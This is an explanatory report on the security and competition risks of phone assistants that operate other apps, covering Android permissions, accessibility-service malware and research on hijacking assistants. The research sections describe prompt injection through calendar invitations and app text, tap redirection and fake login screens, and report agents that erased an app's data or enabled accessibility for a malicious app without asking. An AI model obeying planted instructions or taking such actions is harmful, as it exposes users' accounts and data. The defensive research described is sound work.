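# Security and competition risks of phone assistants that can operate other apps

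## How a phone assistant gets to act inside other apps

A phone assistant is an AI assistant that comes with the phone's system, or has system privileges from the phone's maker, and can carry out tasks in other companies' apps. When the user asks for a taxi or a pizza, it opens an app, goes through the screens, and returns to the user when there is something to confirm or pay for. Google (2026) advertises Gemini for complicated pizza orders and rides with several stops. Scientific American's *The Her Talking Phone May Have Arrived* compares the assistant from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to a secretary.

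To operate another company's app, a phone assistant has to read what the app shows and press its buttons. Ordinary apps cannot do either, and letting an assistant do both leads to disputes over security and market power. An assistant that can read a coffee menu can usually read a bank balance too, and anyone who tricks it can use its access. The company behind the assistant also gains influence over which app gets the customer, and a rival without the same permissions cannot offer the same service.

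Both disputes have already begun. When ByteDance's Doubao phone went on sale in China in December 2025, many of the largest apps blocked it within days. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, reports that banks could not tell the assistant's actions from the customer's, while the phone's defenders dismissed the objections as a fight over traffic and data. In Europe, by contrast, the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains a July 2026 order to Google, objects that almost no assistant except Gemini could act in other apps on Android.

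### The sandbox and the permission levels

Android separates apps by giving each one its own user ID and running it in its own process, much as a shared Unix computer keeps one person's files away from another's. According to *Application Sandbox*, part of the Android Open Source Project's documentation, one app cannot read another's data by default. An attacker generally has to compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system, to break out of an app's sandbox on a properly configured phone. Android 9 added a separate set of access rules for each app written for that version or later, which stops the app from exposing its data to every other app, even by mistake.

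This app sandbox guards files and memory, but it doesn't protect an app from its own user, who can see whatever is on the display and press any of it. The assistant works through the same interface. The operating system passes it the contents of the screen and delivers its taps, so it doesn't need a flaw in the kernel. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had this in mind in 2025 when she warned, in a remark that Sacks quotes, that AI agents threaten to "break the blood-brain barrier between the application layer and the OS layer".

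Android controls such powers through permissions. In Google's *Permissions on Android* they fall into four main levels:

- **Normal** permissions carry very little risk, and the system grants them automatically at installation.
- **Runtime** permissions, also known as "dangerous" ones, cover such things as location, contacts and the microphone. The app has to ask, and the user chooses between allow and deny.
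- **Special** permissions cover particularly powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps. Many of them appear as switches on a settings page.
- **Signature** permissions go only to software that carries the same digital certificate as the app or operating system that defined the permission.

The phone maker normally holds the signing key for permissions that the operating system defines, so a user cannot grant these signature permissions to a downloaded app. Permissions labelled "signature|privileged" are also available to certain apps that the maker has preinstalled with extra rights.

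### Four routes across the sandbox

Android's accessibility service reads the screen aloud for blind users and presses buttons for people who cannot use a touchscreen. The system gives the service a tree of what is on the screen, in which every button, list and line of text is a node. The service can then press a node, scroll a list or send its own swipes and taps, according to Google's *Create an accessibility service*.

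An accessibility service can also take screenshots, except of windows that contain secure content. Only the user can start the service, by turning it on in the phone's settings. Google states in *AccessibilityService*, its reference page for programmers, that these services should only be used to assist users with disabilities, but their functions work just as well for an AI agent or malware.

An app can partly block an assistant from operating it. Its developer can mark a button or field as sensitive, and Android then prevents any accessibility service that has not declared itself a genuine accessibility tool from seeing or pressing it. This protection depends on what the service declares about itself. Google presents it as a new defence in Android 16, but the company's *API Diff Specification* (2023) lists the setting among the additions for Android 14. An app can also check which accessibility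 services are switched on, but that alone does not show whether a particular tap came from one of them.

The Android permission INJECT_EVENTS lets software send key presses and touches to any window on the phone. The Android Open Source Project assigns it the signature level only and says it is not for third-party applications. The system and the command shell that developers use for testing normally hold it.

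Any Android app could once send artificial input to its own windows without the INJECT_EVENTS permission. The Android Open Source Project's code revision *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission* removed that exception.

A phone maker can give an AI partner the INJECT_EVENTS permission by signing the partner's software. ByteDance's assistant got it through a partnership with the manufacturer ZTE, and Sacks writes that no rule prevents other makers from doing the same. The official definition of INJECT_EVENTS covers only input, so an assistant needs a further privilege to capture what apps display, although Sacks describes INJECT_EVENTS as the permission that reads the screen.

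Android does not require the user's consent before software uses the INJECT_EVENTS permission, although ByteDance says it asks for that consent. The developer of the app being operated cannot refuse, and can respond only with risk controls, the automatic checks for fraud and scripted use that can log a user out or freeze an account. These controls are blunt because they act on the customer's account, not on the assistant itself.

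**Screen automation in a separate window.** An assistant that works on the main display keeps the user from doing anything else on the phone, and an incoming call or alarm can disrupt its task. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) reports that Google had this problem with an early prototype, which combined screen recording with the accessibility functions. Opening the app on a virtual display in the background solves it. The assistant takes a screenshot, works out the next step, sends a tap, a swipe or some text, and repeats until the task is finished or the user takes over.

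Google's Computer Control system lets a phone assistant operate other apps. The assistant must come preinstalled and hold a privileged permission. Android Authority found that only apps whose certificates are on a list inside the operating system can get this permission. The user must then approve a system dialog the first time the assistant tries to use a given app. In one session, the assistant can use at most six apps, one after another, and the system can block it from using any others.

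An app's developer does not decide whether an assistant can operate the app. Google's *Android Computer Control* tells developers that they don't need to change anything for an assistant to operate their apps, and it describes no setting for opting out. The assistant's maker may limit which apps the assistant automates. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says that with this feature "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control", where OEM means the phone's manufacturer.

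Some apps provide an interface that assistants can use directly. The developer lists the actions that the app will accept from outside, such as "create note" or "send message". Google's version of this is called App Functions, and Apple's is App Intents. Android keeps an index of the actions, and an assistant with the right permission can look one up and call it with the details filled in. According to Google, the system then wakes the app, which executes the function with its own code. The assistant gets back a result without needing to read the screen.

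An app can refuse by offering no functions to the assistant, and it can tell the assistant from the user because the assistant's requests arrive through a separate interface. Even if an app offers functions, an assistant may not call them. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the connection to Gemini was still in a private preview in May 2026, and only a limited number of apps and assistants could use the full pipeline.

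In agent-to-agent (A2A) arrangements, the assistant sends the app a request, and the app carries out the task and returns the result. The app can work out the steps itself, whereas with App Functions the assistant chooses them from a list of available actions. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app, has its own channel for phone assistants.

| Route | What the assistant can read | What it can do | Who grants access | Can the app refuse? | Can the app tell it from the user? |
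|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | Text and layout of the screen; screenshots, except of secure windows | Press, scroll, swipe, type | The user, in settings | In part, by marking items as sensitive | Not reliably; it can see which services are on |
| INJECT_EVENTS | Nothing by itself; screen capture needs another privilege | Send taps and keystrokes to any app | The phone maker, by signing the software | Only through its risk controls | Chinese banks could not |
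| Separate virtual window | Screenshots of the approved apps | Tap, swipe and type in those apps | The phone maker or Google, then the user | Google describes no way to decline | Google describes no signal |
| App-provided functions | The list of functions and their results | Run the functions on offer | The app, and the system that admits the caller | Yes | Yes |
| A2A | The app's reply | Send a request | The app and the assistant's maker | Yes | Yes |

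### One coffee, ordered four ways

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* includes the sample request "Reorder my last coffee", which a user makes after already picking the shop. If a user with two delivery apps and one café chain's app on the phone says only "get me an iced coffee", the request doesn't specify which app or shop to use.

With an accessibility service, the assistant opens one of the three apps and reads its tree of text, including shop names and prices but also the saved address and perhaps the last few orders. Android does not restrict where that text goes. It can stay on the phone if the assistant's AI model runs there, but if the model runs on a server, the assistant has to send it the text, along with whatever else was on the screen.

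INJECT_EVENTS changes how an assistant's taps reach an app, but the assistant still has to read the screen. Sacks relays a Chinese press account that says the Doubao phone uploads an image of the screen at each step that requires planning. According to that account, the server doesn't store the images or use them to train models. If the user has turned on the assistant's memory, a preference such as iced coffee without sugar stays on the device. Ordering one coffee can therefore send a dozen images of the user's screen to ByteDance, and the user has to trust what the company says about how it handles them.

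The screen images from a virtual window are much the same, but they show only the apps the user has approved. As with the accessibility service, whether they leave the phone depends on where the model runs. If Gemini can complete the task through a Connected App, a service with a direct link to Gemini, it uses that link instead of operating the screen. Once the coffee is in the basket, Google has the user take control to finish the purchase.

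An app-provided function needs far less of the user's data. The assistant calls a function such as "order drink" with a size and a pickup time, and the app returns a price and an order number. The assistant's maker learns that this user wants an iced coffee, plus whatever the app returns. The saved address and order history can stay inside the app. With A2A, the assistant might instead pass on the user's exact words and let the app ask about sugar.

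The route also affects who chooses the café. On the first three routes, the assistant picks a delivery app and then picks a café from the app's list. The delivery app still ranks that list, but a café that paid for the top position was paying for a person's attention, and a model may ignore the placement. With a function or A2A, the delivery app chooses the café, but only if the assistant calls that app. On every route, the assistant chooses the app unless the user names one, so better privacy does not end the competition dispute.

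Sacks notes that many developers hesitate to let agents operate their apps because they can lose data, traffic and advertising revenue. She also reports Chinese proposals to treat agents as gatekeepers under antitrust law. This would prevent ByteDance's agent Doubao, for example, from steering buyers to the shopping service of Douyin, which ByteDance also owns.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text or an image in content that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows it as if it were the user's instruction. This works because the language model processes the user's request and the contents of the screen together and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. The planted text may be invisible to the user. Google warns that it could appear in a website, an email or an app's content, and could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation,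 change a delivery address or send messages through an app's chat function.

The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the assistant is able to do. Suppose a café's listing in a coffee app contains such an instruction. An assistant that can only call an "order drink" function could at worst order the wrong drink or too many drinks, but one that can read and press anything on the phone could go on to open the user's messages or bank app. The sandbox still keeps the coffee app from reaching the bank app directly, but the assistant has legitimate access to both, so it can read the instruction in one and act on it in the other. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its real authority for the wrong person.

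If text in any app can affect what the assistant does in any other, six apps give 30 directed pairs and forty apps give 1,560. Most of those pairs would be useless to an attacker, and the count doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. Limiting the number of apps in a session is still a real safeguard because it removes many of these pairs, but a session with six apps remains exposed.

App-provided interfaces reduce the problem but don't remove it. In one example from Google's overview, an assistant fetches a noodle recipe from a friend's email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. Both steps use functions the apps chose to offer, but the text of the email, which anyone could have written, still passes through the model.

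The usual last safeguard is to ask the user to confirm an action. Google says in *Android's Agentic Future* that it designs Gemini to require confirmation before purchases and is building further defences against prompt injection into Android. Confirmation protects only the steps that trigger it, and reading a private message while ordering a coffee ordinarily would not.

### Who has to agree

Dual authorisation is the rule that an assistant may act in an app only if both the user and the app have authorised it. The user's consent alone does not give the assistant access.

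App-provided interfaces satisfy the app's side of the rule by design, because an assistant can call only what the developer has offered. The other routes can all run without the app's agreement, and people dispute whether they should. Sacks sets out the case against requiring the app's permission as well as the user's, which is that the phone's owner owns the data and has already told the agent to act, so the app has nothing left to authorise.

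In its order, the European Commission refers to tasks that "the apps and the user have chosen" to make available through app-provided interfaces. For screen automation, it mentions the user's consent but no choice by the app. The difference matters because apps could have different reasons to veto an assistant. A bank could keep an unproven assistant away from transfers, and a shopping platform could keep out an assistant that sends its customers elsewhere.

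## Abuse of Android's accessibility service by malware

Criminals used Android's accessibility service to operate other companies' apps years before AI assistants did. Years of malware attacks therefore show the damage that software with this access can do. Since 2017, Google has been trying to stop criminals from using the service without taking it away from the disabled people who need it.

### Cloak and Dagger

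By 2017, security researchers knew that malware could press buttons through the accessibility service, but the phone's owner would normally see it happening. *Cloak and Dagger*, a paper published that year by Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, showed how malware could hide this activity with a second permission, which lets an app draw over other apps. Music players and Facebook Messenger use this permission for floating buttons. An app with both permissions could operate the phone while showing the owner something harmless. The researchers' test app could steal passwords, PINs and the one-time codes that many services require in addition to a password. It could also install another app with every permission enabled.

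The test app needed two permissions. The Play Store granted the drawing permission automatically, and the app used it to trick people into switching on the accessibility service. The researchers had 20 people try the app and then log in to Facebook with a test account. The app took over the phone and stole the login, and nobody suspected an attack. Even after the researchers said that the app was malicious, no participant could identify anything unusual. Twenty people are too few to estimate how often such an attack would succeed, but the result casts doubt on any safeguard that relies on the owner noticing an attack.

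Android already withheld the contents of password fields from accessibility services and warned owners before they turned one on. Google acknowledged the problems the researchers reported but had no complete fix when the paper came out, because most of the attacks followed from the design of the permissions. The researchers proposed that developers mark the sensitive parts of their apps so that Android could protect them. Google added a narrower version of this in Android 14, with its setting for sensitive buttons and fields.

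A ban on uses other than helping disabled people would have affected many legitimate apps. Of the 4,455 top Play Store apps that Fratantonio and colleagues examined, 24 used the accessibility service, and none of these was purely for disabled people. Most were security products such as password managers and antivirus apps. *Kindness is a Risky Business* (Diao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger scan of apps, which also found widespread misuse. The paper attributes this partly to Android's design, which did not restrict the purposes for which an app could use the service.

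### What banking trojans do with the service

A banking trojan is malware that poses as an ordinary app and steals from the victim's accounts. Many trojans don't reveal their attack code until they find a particular bank's app on the phone. *DVa* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that makes a test phone appear to have any of 37,000 popular apps and traces which parts of the malware's code belong to which target. In a test on ten malware families, the tool found 206 of 220 known targets.

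The researchers ran it on 9,850 malware samples from August to December 2022. They identified targets for 4,291 of the samples, and these targets came to 215 different apps:

| Kind of app | Apps targeted | Malware samples targeting them |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 159 | 3,579 |
| Cryptocurrency | 16 | 1,130 |
| Shopping | 13 | 257 |
| Social media | 11 | 539 |
| Transport | 6 | 45 |
| Authentication | 5 | 3,022 |
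| Communication | 5 | 1,374 |

One sample can target several kinds of app, so the last column adds up to more than 4,291. The figures count malicious files, not infected phones. The study included only files that requested the accessibility permission, so it can't show what share of all Android malware uses that permission.

Of the samples aimed at banks, 3,296 could steal login credentials, while only 755, about a fifth, could carry out transactions in the bank's app by themselves. Security companies had already listed 89 apps from which the well-known trojan Cerberus could steal credentials. Xu and colleagues found that it could also make automatic transfers in 12 more, including the American banking app Chime.

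Seventy percent of the samples targeted the five authentication apps. These apps, such as Google Authenticator, display two-factor codes, which are supposed to stop a thief who has only the password. If the code appears on the same phone as the bank's app, malware that reads the screen can get both the password and the code. The researchers tested 11 leading authenticator apps on Android 14, and only two, 2FAS and Dashlane, hid their codes from an untrusted accessibility service.

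Malware also uses the service to defend itself. Of all the samples, 92% contained code to stop the owner from withdrawing the accessibility permission, and 89% could disable Google Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner.

Antivirus software has trouble telling such malware from ordinary automation. At least five antivirus engines had flagged each file in the collection. The researchers found no target for 945 files, although nothing had obviously gone wrong with the test. They inspected ten of these by hand, and six were general utilities, such as file managers, that used the accessibility service for convenience.

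### Losses in Singapore

According to police figures reported by Fintech News Singapore (2024), at least 1,899 people in Singapore fell victim to malware scams in 2023 and lost more than S$34.1 million, or about S$18,000 each. The malware gave scammers remote access to the victim's phone and banking details. Many of the fake apps used in the scams offered food, home cleaning or pet grooming.

Losses then fell from S$9.1 million in the first half of 2023 to S$295,000 in the first half of 2024, and police-recorded cases fell from 687 to 95, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$385.6mil in first half of 2024* (2024). Aileen Yap of the Singapore police's Anti-Scam Command credited anti-malware measures in banking apps and extra Android protections from Google and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. Malaysian police arrested two suspects on 12 June 2024, too late to explain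 much of the drop. Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025) also lists malware scams among those that declined over the whole year.

This is encouraging evidence that restrictions can work, though the figures don't separate the effect of the banks' measures from Google's. They also cover all malware scams, whether or not the malware used the accessibility service. The problem continues on a smaller scale. *Singapore Android users lose over US$53,000 in less than 3 months* (Chen, 2026) reports at least eight cases between April and mid-June 2026, in scams aimed at older people.

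### Google's restrictions from 2017 to 2026

Google first tried to limit the accessibility service to apps that used it to help disabled users. In November 2017 it warned developers by email that it might remove apps from the Play Store if they did not explain within 30 days how they used the service for that purpose. 9to5Google, which published the email, named the password manager LastPass and the automation app Tasker among the apps at risk. By early December, Google had paused the deadline. In a second email, which Android Police (2017) reproduced, it said it was evaluating "responsible and innovative uses" and invited developers to make a case for their apps.

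In 2021 Google divided the apps into two groups instead. Apps whose primary purpose is to support people with disabilities, such as screen readers and Braille systems, can declare themselves accessibility tools. Other apps may still use the service, but they must tell users what data they collect through it and get their consent. From 3 November 2021, Google also required apps written for Android 12 to submit a declaration and get approval. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* lists assistants, automation tools and password managers among the apps that are not accessibility tools.

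Play Store rules don't apply to sideloaded apps, which people install from a website or a message instead of an app store. Android 13 therefore made it harder to give these apps access to the accessibility service or to notifications. Android 15 extended the restriction to other powerful permissions, including those for reading text messages and drawing over other apps (Android Authority, *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users*, 2024). The phone's owner can still lift the restriction for a particular app in the settings. Android Authority considers whether Google's real aim was to keep people in its own store, but points out that apps from rival stores are exempt if the store uses Android's standard installation method for app stores.

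Malware authors adapted to the restrictions in Android 13 and 14, according to Kaspersky's *Restricted Settings in Android 13 and 14*. Xu and colleagues tested 14 malware samples on Android 13 and observed 28 of the 42 malicious behaviours they had found on Android 9. Four samples were incompatible with Android 13 and would not install. Play Protect at first blocked eight of the other ten, but it missed slightly altered copies, and the samples that ran kept all their malicious behaviours. The study showed that Android 13 offered little protection once a victim had granted the accessibility permission. It assumed that victims had already done so, so it did not test how many people the new restriction would stop from granting it.

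Google's next rule dealt directly with AI agents. Since 28 January 2026, its Play policy has barred apps from using the accessibility service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions". Google's *Preview* of the change calls this a clarification of existing rules and warns that such apps can act without the user's knowledge or get around privacy controls. Apps may still follow a fixed script written by a person, such as "if this happens, do that". Accessibility tools may act autonomously when this serves their core purpose of helping disabled people.

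The rule puts general AI agents from the Play Store at a disadvantage to Google's Gemini. They can't use the accessibility service to plan and carry out tasks in other apps, while Gemini can carry out such tasks through Computer Control, which is open only to preinstalled assistants. If a developer offers an agent for direct download instead, the user has to get past the restriction on sideloaded apps.

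Later in 2026, Google blocked more apps from using the accessibility service, but only in Advanced Protection Mode. This mode, introduced with Android 16, is a single switch that turns on Android's strongest defences but makes the phone somewhat less convenient to use. Google's *Advanced Protection Mode* describes it as a feature for at-risk users. Only accessibility tools can now use the service in this mode. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) found in a test version that the system also withdraws the permission from apps that already have it.

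Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists the block as part of Android 17. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Google limits Android accessibility API to curb malware abuse* instead say Android 17.2. That is probably a misreading of Android 17 Beta 2, the trial version in which Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reported the change.

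Advanced Protection Mode doesn't protect people who never turn it on, and they may include many of those most likely to install a fake app. The block also works only if the accessibility-tool label is truthful. Xu and colleagues expected malware to get past Google's checks on that label, because an app can pass review and then load malicious code later. For Android 17 phones in general, Google is adding a monitor that checks running apps for suspicious behaviour, including abuse of the accessibility permission, and warns the owner. Because the monitor checks what an app does, it may catch malware that has the right label.

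### Malware that uses a language model

Malware authors have to write a lot of code to recognise what is on the screen. The average attack routine in DVa's samples used 19 system functions to read the screen and two to act on it. A script written for one phone or one bank's app can fail when the layout changes. A language model can read an unfamiliar screen and suggest the next tap, so the author doesn't have to prepare for every layout.

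In February 2026 the security company ESET reported PromptSpy, the first known Android malware to use generative AI to operate a phone's interface. The malware sends Google's Gemini a description of the screen, gets back an instruction, carries it out through the accessibility service and sends the new screen. A phone assistant uses much the same loop to order a coffee. PromptSpy uses it only to keep itself running when the owner or the system tries to close it. Its main function is more conventional. It gives a human attacker remote control of the phone and can capture the lock-screen PIN.

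PromptSpy may be only a proof of concept. ESET had not seen it on any of its customers' phones, and it never appeared on Google Play. But ESET found a fake bank page in Spanish and a website that had apparently distributed the malware, which suggest that someone was preparing to use it for fraud in Argentina. Play Protect blocks the known versions.

In September 2026, researchers at the security company Zimperium described RatHat, a trojan that gives AI a larger role. The News International's *New Android malware uses AI to take over your phone* (2026) reports that an AI assistant decides where RatHat taps and scrolls on the infected phone. The trojan spreads through text messages and advertisements that lead to fake download pages for streaming apps and browsers. It steals bank logins, authentication codes and screen-lock PINs, according to Arntz's *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank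 logins and PINs* (2026).

Criminals also use AI for other parts of the work. Group-IB's *RemControl* (2026) reports that the makers of RemControl, a trojan aimed at banks in Europe, the Middle East and Canada, used AI to build the fake screens it places over real apps. The trojan takes over the phone through the accessibility service (Coker, 2026, *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control*). Another trojan, ArcticRAT, uses the Grok model to find security codes in stolen messages (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft*).

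AI makes it easier to attack many different phones and apps, which could make it worthwhile for criminals to target smaller banks they had ignored. It does not give malware new access, however. PromptSpy still works only if the victim installs it and turns on the accessibility service, so the older defences still matter.

### The cost to disabled users and automation apps

Blind people need their screen readers to work in every app, including banking apps. An app can refuse to share its screen when it detects an untrusted accessibility service, but Xu and colleagues warn that this also blocks legitimate tools. They describe a less drastic approach from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose app asks the user to approve such a service by shaking the phone, which malware can't do. This resembles dual authorisation, since the app and the user both take part in the decision, but shaking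 a phone is difficult for some disabled people.

*A11y and Privacy don't have to be mutually exclusive* (Huang, Backes and Bugiel, 2021) proposed restricting what an accessibility service can do with the information it reads, and adapted two real apps to show this was feasible. Xu and colleagues rebuilt the defence and tested it on Android 13. It stopped all the malware's attempts to record the screen's contents, but 17 of the original 42 malicious behaviours still worked, including almost half of those that navigated through other apps. Such a defence would probably also disable any AI assistant that has to send the screen's contents to a model on a server.

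Google has tried to spare disabled people from its strictest rules by exempting accessibility tools, but the exemption depends on an app's main purpose rather than on who uses it. Google says, for example, that a general voice assistant does not qualify even if it helps people with motor impairments in some situations. Someone who relies on such an assistant or automation app because tapping is painful would have to choose between it and Advanced Protection Mode. The limits on sideloaded apps also affect disabled people, because Google acknowledges on a help page that they may need to lift the restriction to use an app designed for them, and the option to do so is several menus deep.

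The effect on makers of automation apps depends on the rule. In Advanced Protection Mode, Tasker-style tools, launchers and password managers lose any functions that depend on the accessibility service, and heise's *Android 17* warns that some apps could become useless. Because people choose to turn the mode on, this seems a reasonable trade-off for a journalist or activist who fears a targeted attack. The January rule is harder to defend as a pure security measure because it applies to everyone who gets apps from the Play Store, and a user who understands the risk can't opt out, even for an AI agent from a reputable company.

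### A phone maker's assistant with the same powers

Most of this malware has to trick the owner into installing it and then into turning on the accessibility service. A phone maker's assistant doesn't need either deception. It comes from a company that customers can identify and regulators can punish, and that has little reason to steal from its customers. The malware figures are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often a vetted assistant will steal from its users.

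The malware is better evidence of what could happen if an attacker took control of the assistant through prompt injection, which vetting the assistant's maker does not prevent. An assistant with full access to the screen could then expose the same login details and codes that a trojan steals, or make the same payments. Google's limits on the accessibility service would not necessarily help. Some Chinese phone makers' assistants use that service, but an assistant with the INJECT_EVENTS permission can send taps without it.

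An assistant that can open both a bank's app and the authenticator app can complete both steps of a two-factor login, so the second step no longer proves that the owner is present. The phone's maker could block the assistant from opening authenticator apps and require a fingerprint for payments, which the assistant can't supply. It could also put the assistant's off switch on a screen the assistant can't operate, since many of the trojans in DVa's collection could stop their victims from switching them off.

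## Security research on hijacking phone assistants

Security researchers have hijacked phone assistants in two main ways. The first, prompt injection, can be delivered through an email or a product listing, for example, and needs no access to the phone. The second uses a malicious app on the phone to interfere with what the assistant sees or presses. The victim has to install the app, as with a banking trojan, but it may need far fewer permissions than a trojan does.

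Research on hijacking phone assistants is recent. *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (2024) identified 34 possible attacks on agents that operate phone screens, but its experiments included no live systems. Later studies have attacked working products, including Google's Gemini and assistants built by phone makers. Most studies still use open-source research agents, many of which run on a PC and control the phone over a cable or Wi-Fi. Anyone can examine these agents, but they and commercial assistants each have some weaknesses that the other lacks.

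### Calendar invitations and emails sent to Gemini users

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini's web and mobile versions and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. An attacker who has only the victim's email address can send an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document with instructions in its title or subject line. The attack starts only when the victim asks an ordinary question, such as what meetings are coming up. Gemini then reads the planted title along with the rest of the calendar and can follow the instructions in it.

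The researchers got Gemini to read out abuse, delete calendar events, switch on a boiler and open the windows of an apartment. On Android, they could also make it launch other apps. Gemini opened Zoom and streamed the victim's video to the attacker's meeting, revealed the phone's approximate location, and sent meeting titles and the subject line of an email to an outside website. The researchers ran all the tests on their own accounts.

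Google had designed Gemini to prevent some of this. A main model plans each task and calls on specialised agents for services such as Google Calendar and Google Home. The Calendar agent could not start the Home agent or share its private working context. But it had to pass its output to the main model, and that output contained the attacker's words. The main model could then start the Home agent later in the conversation. It did so with Gemini's built-in tools, so restricting an assistant to approved functions would not by itself stop this kind of attack.

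The paper describes 14 attack scenarios and rates ten of them as high risk or worse, mainly because they need no special equipment and rely on questions that people ask every day. For three of the 14 (phishing, disinformation and a worm that would spread by email), the researchers extrapolate or rely on earlier work. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible against a product in everyday use, but not how often they would succeed. A stranger's invitation may not reach the calendar, depending on the victim's settings. An invitation from someone the victim has corresponded with, such as a colleague or a former partner, is more likely to get through.

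Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix them. That June, the company said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and software that detects prompt injections, and that it had deployed these to all users before the paper came out. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its live product.

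Google said it had tested the fixes internally. The researchers estimate that their own recommended defences would together reduce every risk to medium or lower. They based this estimate on the skill, equipment and time an attacker would then need, rather than on repeating the attacks against a protected assistant.

### Misleading text inside ordinary apps

An assistant that operates screens also has to read sellers' descriptions, strangers' posts and the names of files that others have shared. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats*, measured how easily such text misleads an agent. They built a tool that alters the parts of an Android app that outsiders can normally write, such as a post's title, and shows the agent the altered screen. The planted text averaged about ten tokens, the length of a short phrase.

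The researchers tested six agents on 122 tasks in 12 apps. The planted text misled the agents in 42.0% of cases on average, and their task completion rate fell from 30.8% to 17.2%. An agent counted as misled if it pressed the wrong item or gave up too early, so the 42.0% does not measure theft or data loss. Misled agents sometimes recovered from the mistake and finished the task.

Liu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent was asked to delete certain recipes but encountered an attacker's false message that the task was impossible. The agent treated the app as broken, went to the phone's settings and erased all of the app's data without asking the user. The attacker's message had not told it to do this.

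Results also varied widely around the average. The planted text misled UI-TARS-1.5, the only commercial agent in the test, in 8.8% of cases, and every other agent in more than 30%. The researchers suspect that UI-TARS did better because its developers trained it specifically to operate interfaces. They left out the Doubao phone and Apple's Siri, which they classed as still in preview or not yet released.

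How often an assistant is misled also depends on the underlying model. In a separate test on more than 3,000 scenarios built from commercial apps, GPT-4o was misled 53.9% of the time, GPT-5 17.5% and Claude 4 Sonnet 13.7%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better still. GPT-5 was misled more often when it worked from screenshots (16.6%) than from a text description of the screen (11.5%), and most often when it had both (24.5%). This could disadvantage assistants that rely on screenshots, such as those using Google's Computer Control, although Claude did no worse with both than with text alone.

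*GhostEI-Bench* (2025), another test of eight agents, found that many models were vulnerable in 40% to 55% of cases. The two studies use different tasks, so their similar figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that the problem extends beyond one badly designed agent. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) also sorts its tests into five ways of delivering the malicious content and seven kinds of harm. These categories are useful because an agent may reasonably trust some sources more than others, and because opening the wrong page does much less harm than sending someone's private messages to a stranger.

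### Attacks by another app on the same phone

A malicious app on the phone can also exploit an agent's delay in responding. After looking at the screen, the agent has to wait for its model's answer before it taps anything. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked six open-source agents and measured delays of about 4 to 15 seconds in five of them. During the delay, the malicious app can bring a different app to the front, so the agent's tap lands on whatever is now at that spot, such as a purchase button.

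In this attack, the model chooses the right action for the screen it saw, but Android delivers the tap to whatever screen is showing when the tap arrives. Software that looks for deceptive text can't detect the attack because it contains none. The researchers hid the attack in a working notes app that had none of the permissions Android classes as dangerous, and none of the 67 malware-scanning engines on VirusTotal flagged it.

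Redirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents. The researchers then tried 15 tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app, deleting files and buying something online. Some of these needed several redirected taps in a row. Two agents carried out all 15 tasks for the attacker, and the most resistant agent carried out ten.

When the attacker's notes app opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often switched on the accessibility service for it without further prompting, apparently because they assumed that the app needed it. Banking trojans have to persuade a person to do this. If a phone assistant can reach the same settings, Android's rule that only the user can turn on the service gives users much less protection.

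One of the paper's co-authors works for the phone maker Honor, but the tests did not include any phone maker's assistant. Qian and colleagues argue that the delay affects every agent that reads the screen, chooses an action and then taps, whichever Android function delivers the tap. That is a good reason to expect the problem in commercial assistants, but their makers control the operating system and could have it cancel a tap when the app on screen has changed.

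Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tried seven attacks on five open-source agents that run from a PC, repeating each attack 20 times on each agent. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks. In one, a malicious app showed a fake login page when the agent opened WeChat, and all five agents entered the user's login details in all 20 trials. The app needed the accessibility permission for this attack.

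Another attack displayed on-screen text too faint for a person to notice. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read it in at least 18 of 20 attempts. The text was a harmless sentence, so the test did not measure whether the models would obey hidden instructions. Still, a user who watches the assistant work may not see what is influencing it.

The most serious attack let a phone app run commands on the PC that controlled the agent. It worked in every trial on four of the five agents, but it would not work on an assistant that runs without a PC. Zhang and colleagues also say safer programming prevents it entirely. The faint text and the fake login are more relevant to phone makers because they exploit how an agent reads the screen. An assistant might avoid the faint text if the system kept other apps' overlays out of the image it gives the model.

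How realistic these attacks are depends partly on the permissions they need. *MobileProbe* (2026) tests only attacks that earlier researchers have documented and that an outsider can carry out without special privileges: instructions in emails and messages, misleading notifications, and deceptive dialogs in an altered copy of an app. The tap redirection also needs no dangerous permission, but the faint text needs permission to draw over other apps. As the malware cases show, criminals can often get people to grant such permissions.

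### Commercial assistants compared with research prototypes

In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on five research prototypes and four commercial agents. They withheld the names of the commercial agents, some of which were built in by phone makers and some made by other developers. The attacker controls a harmless-looking app, which may have permission to draw over other apps. The researchers ran ten trials of most attacks.

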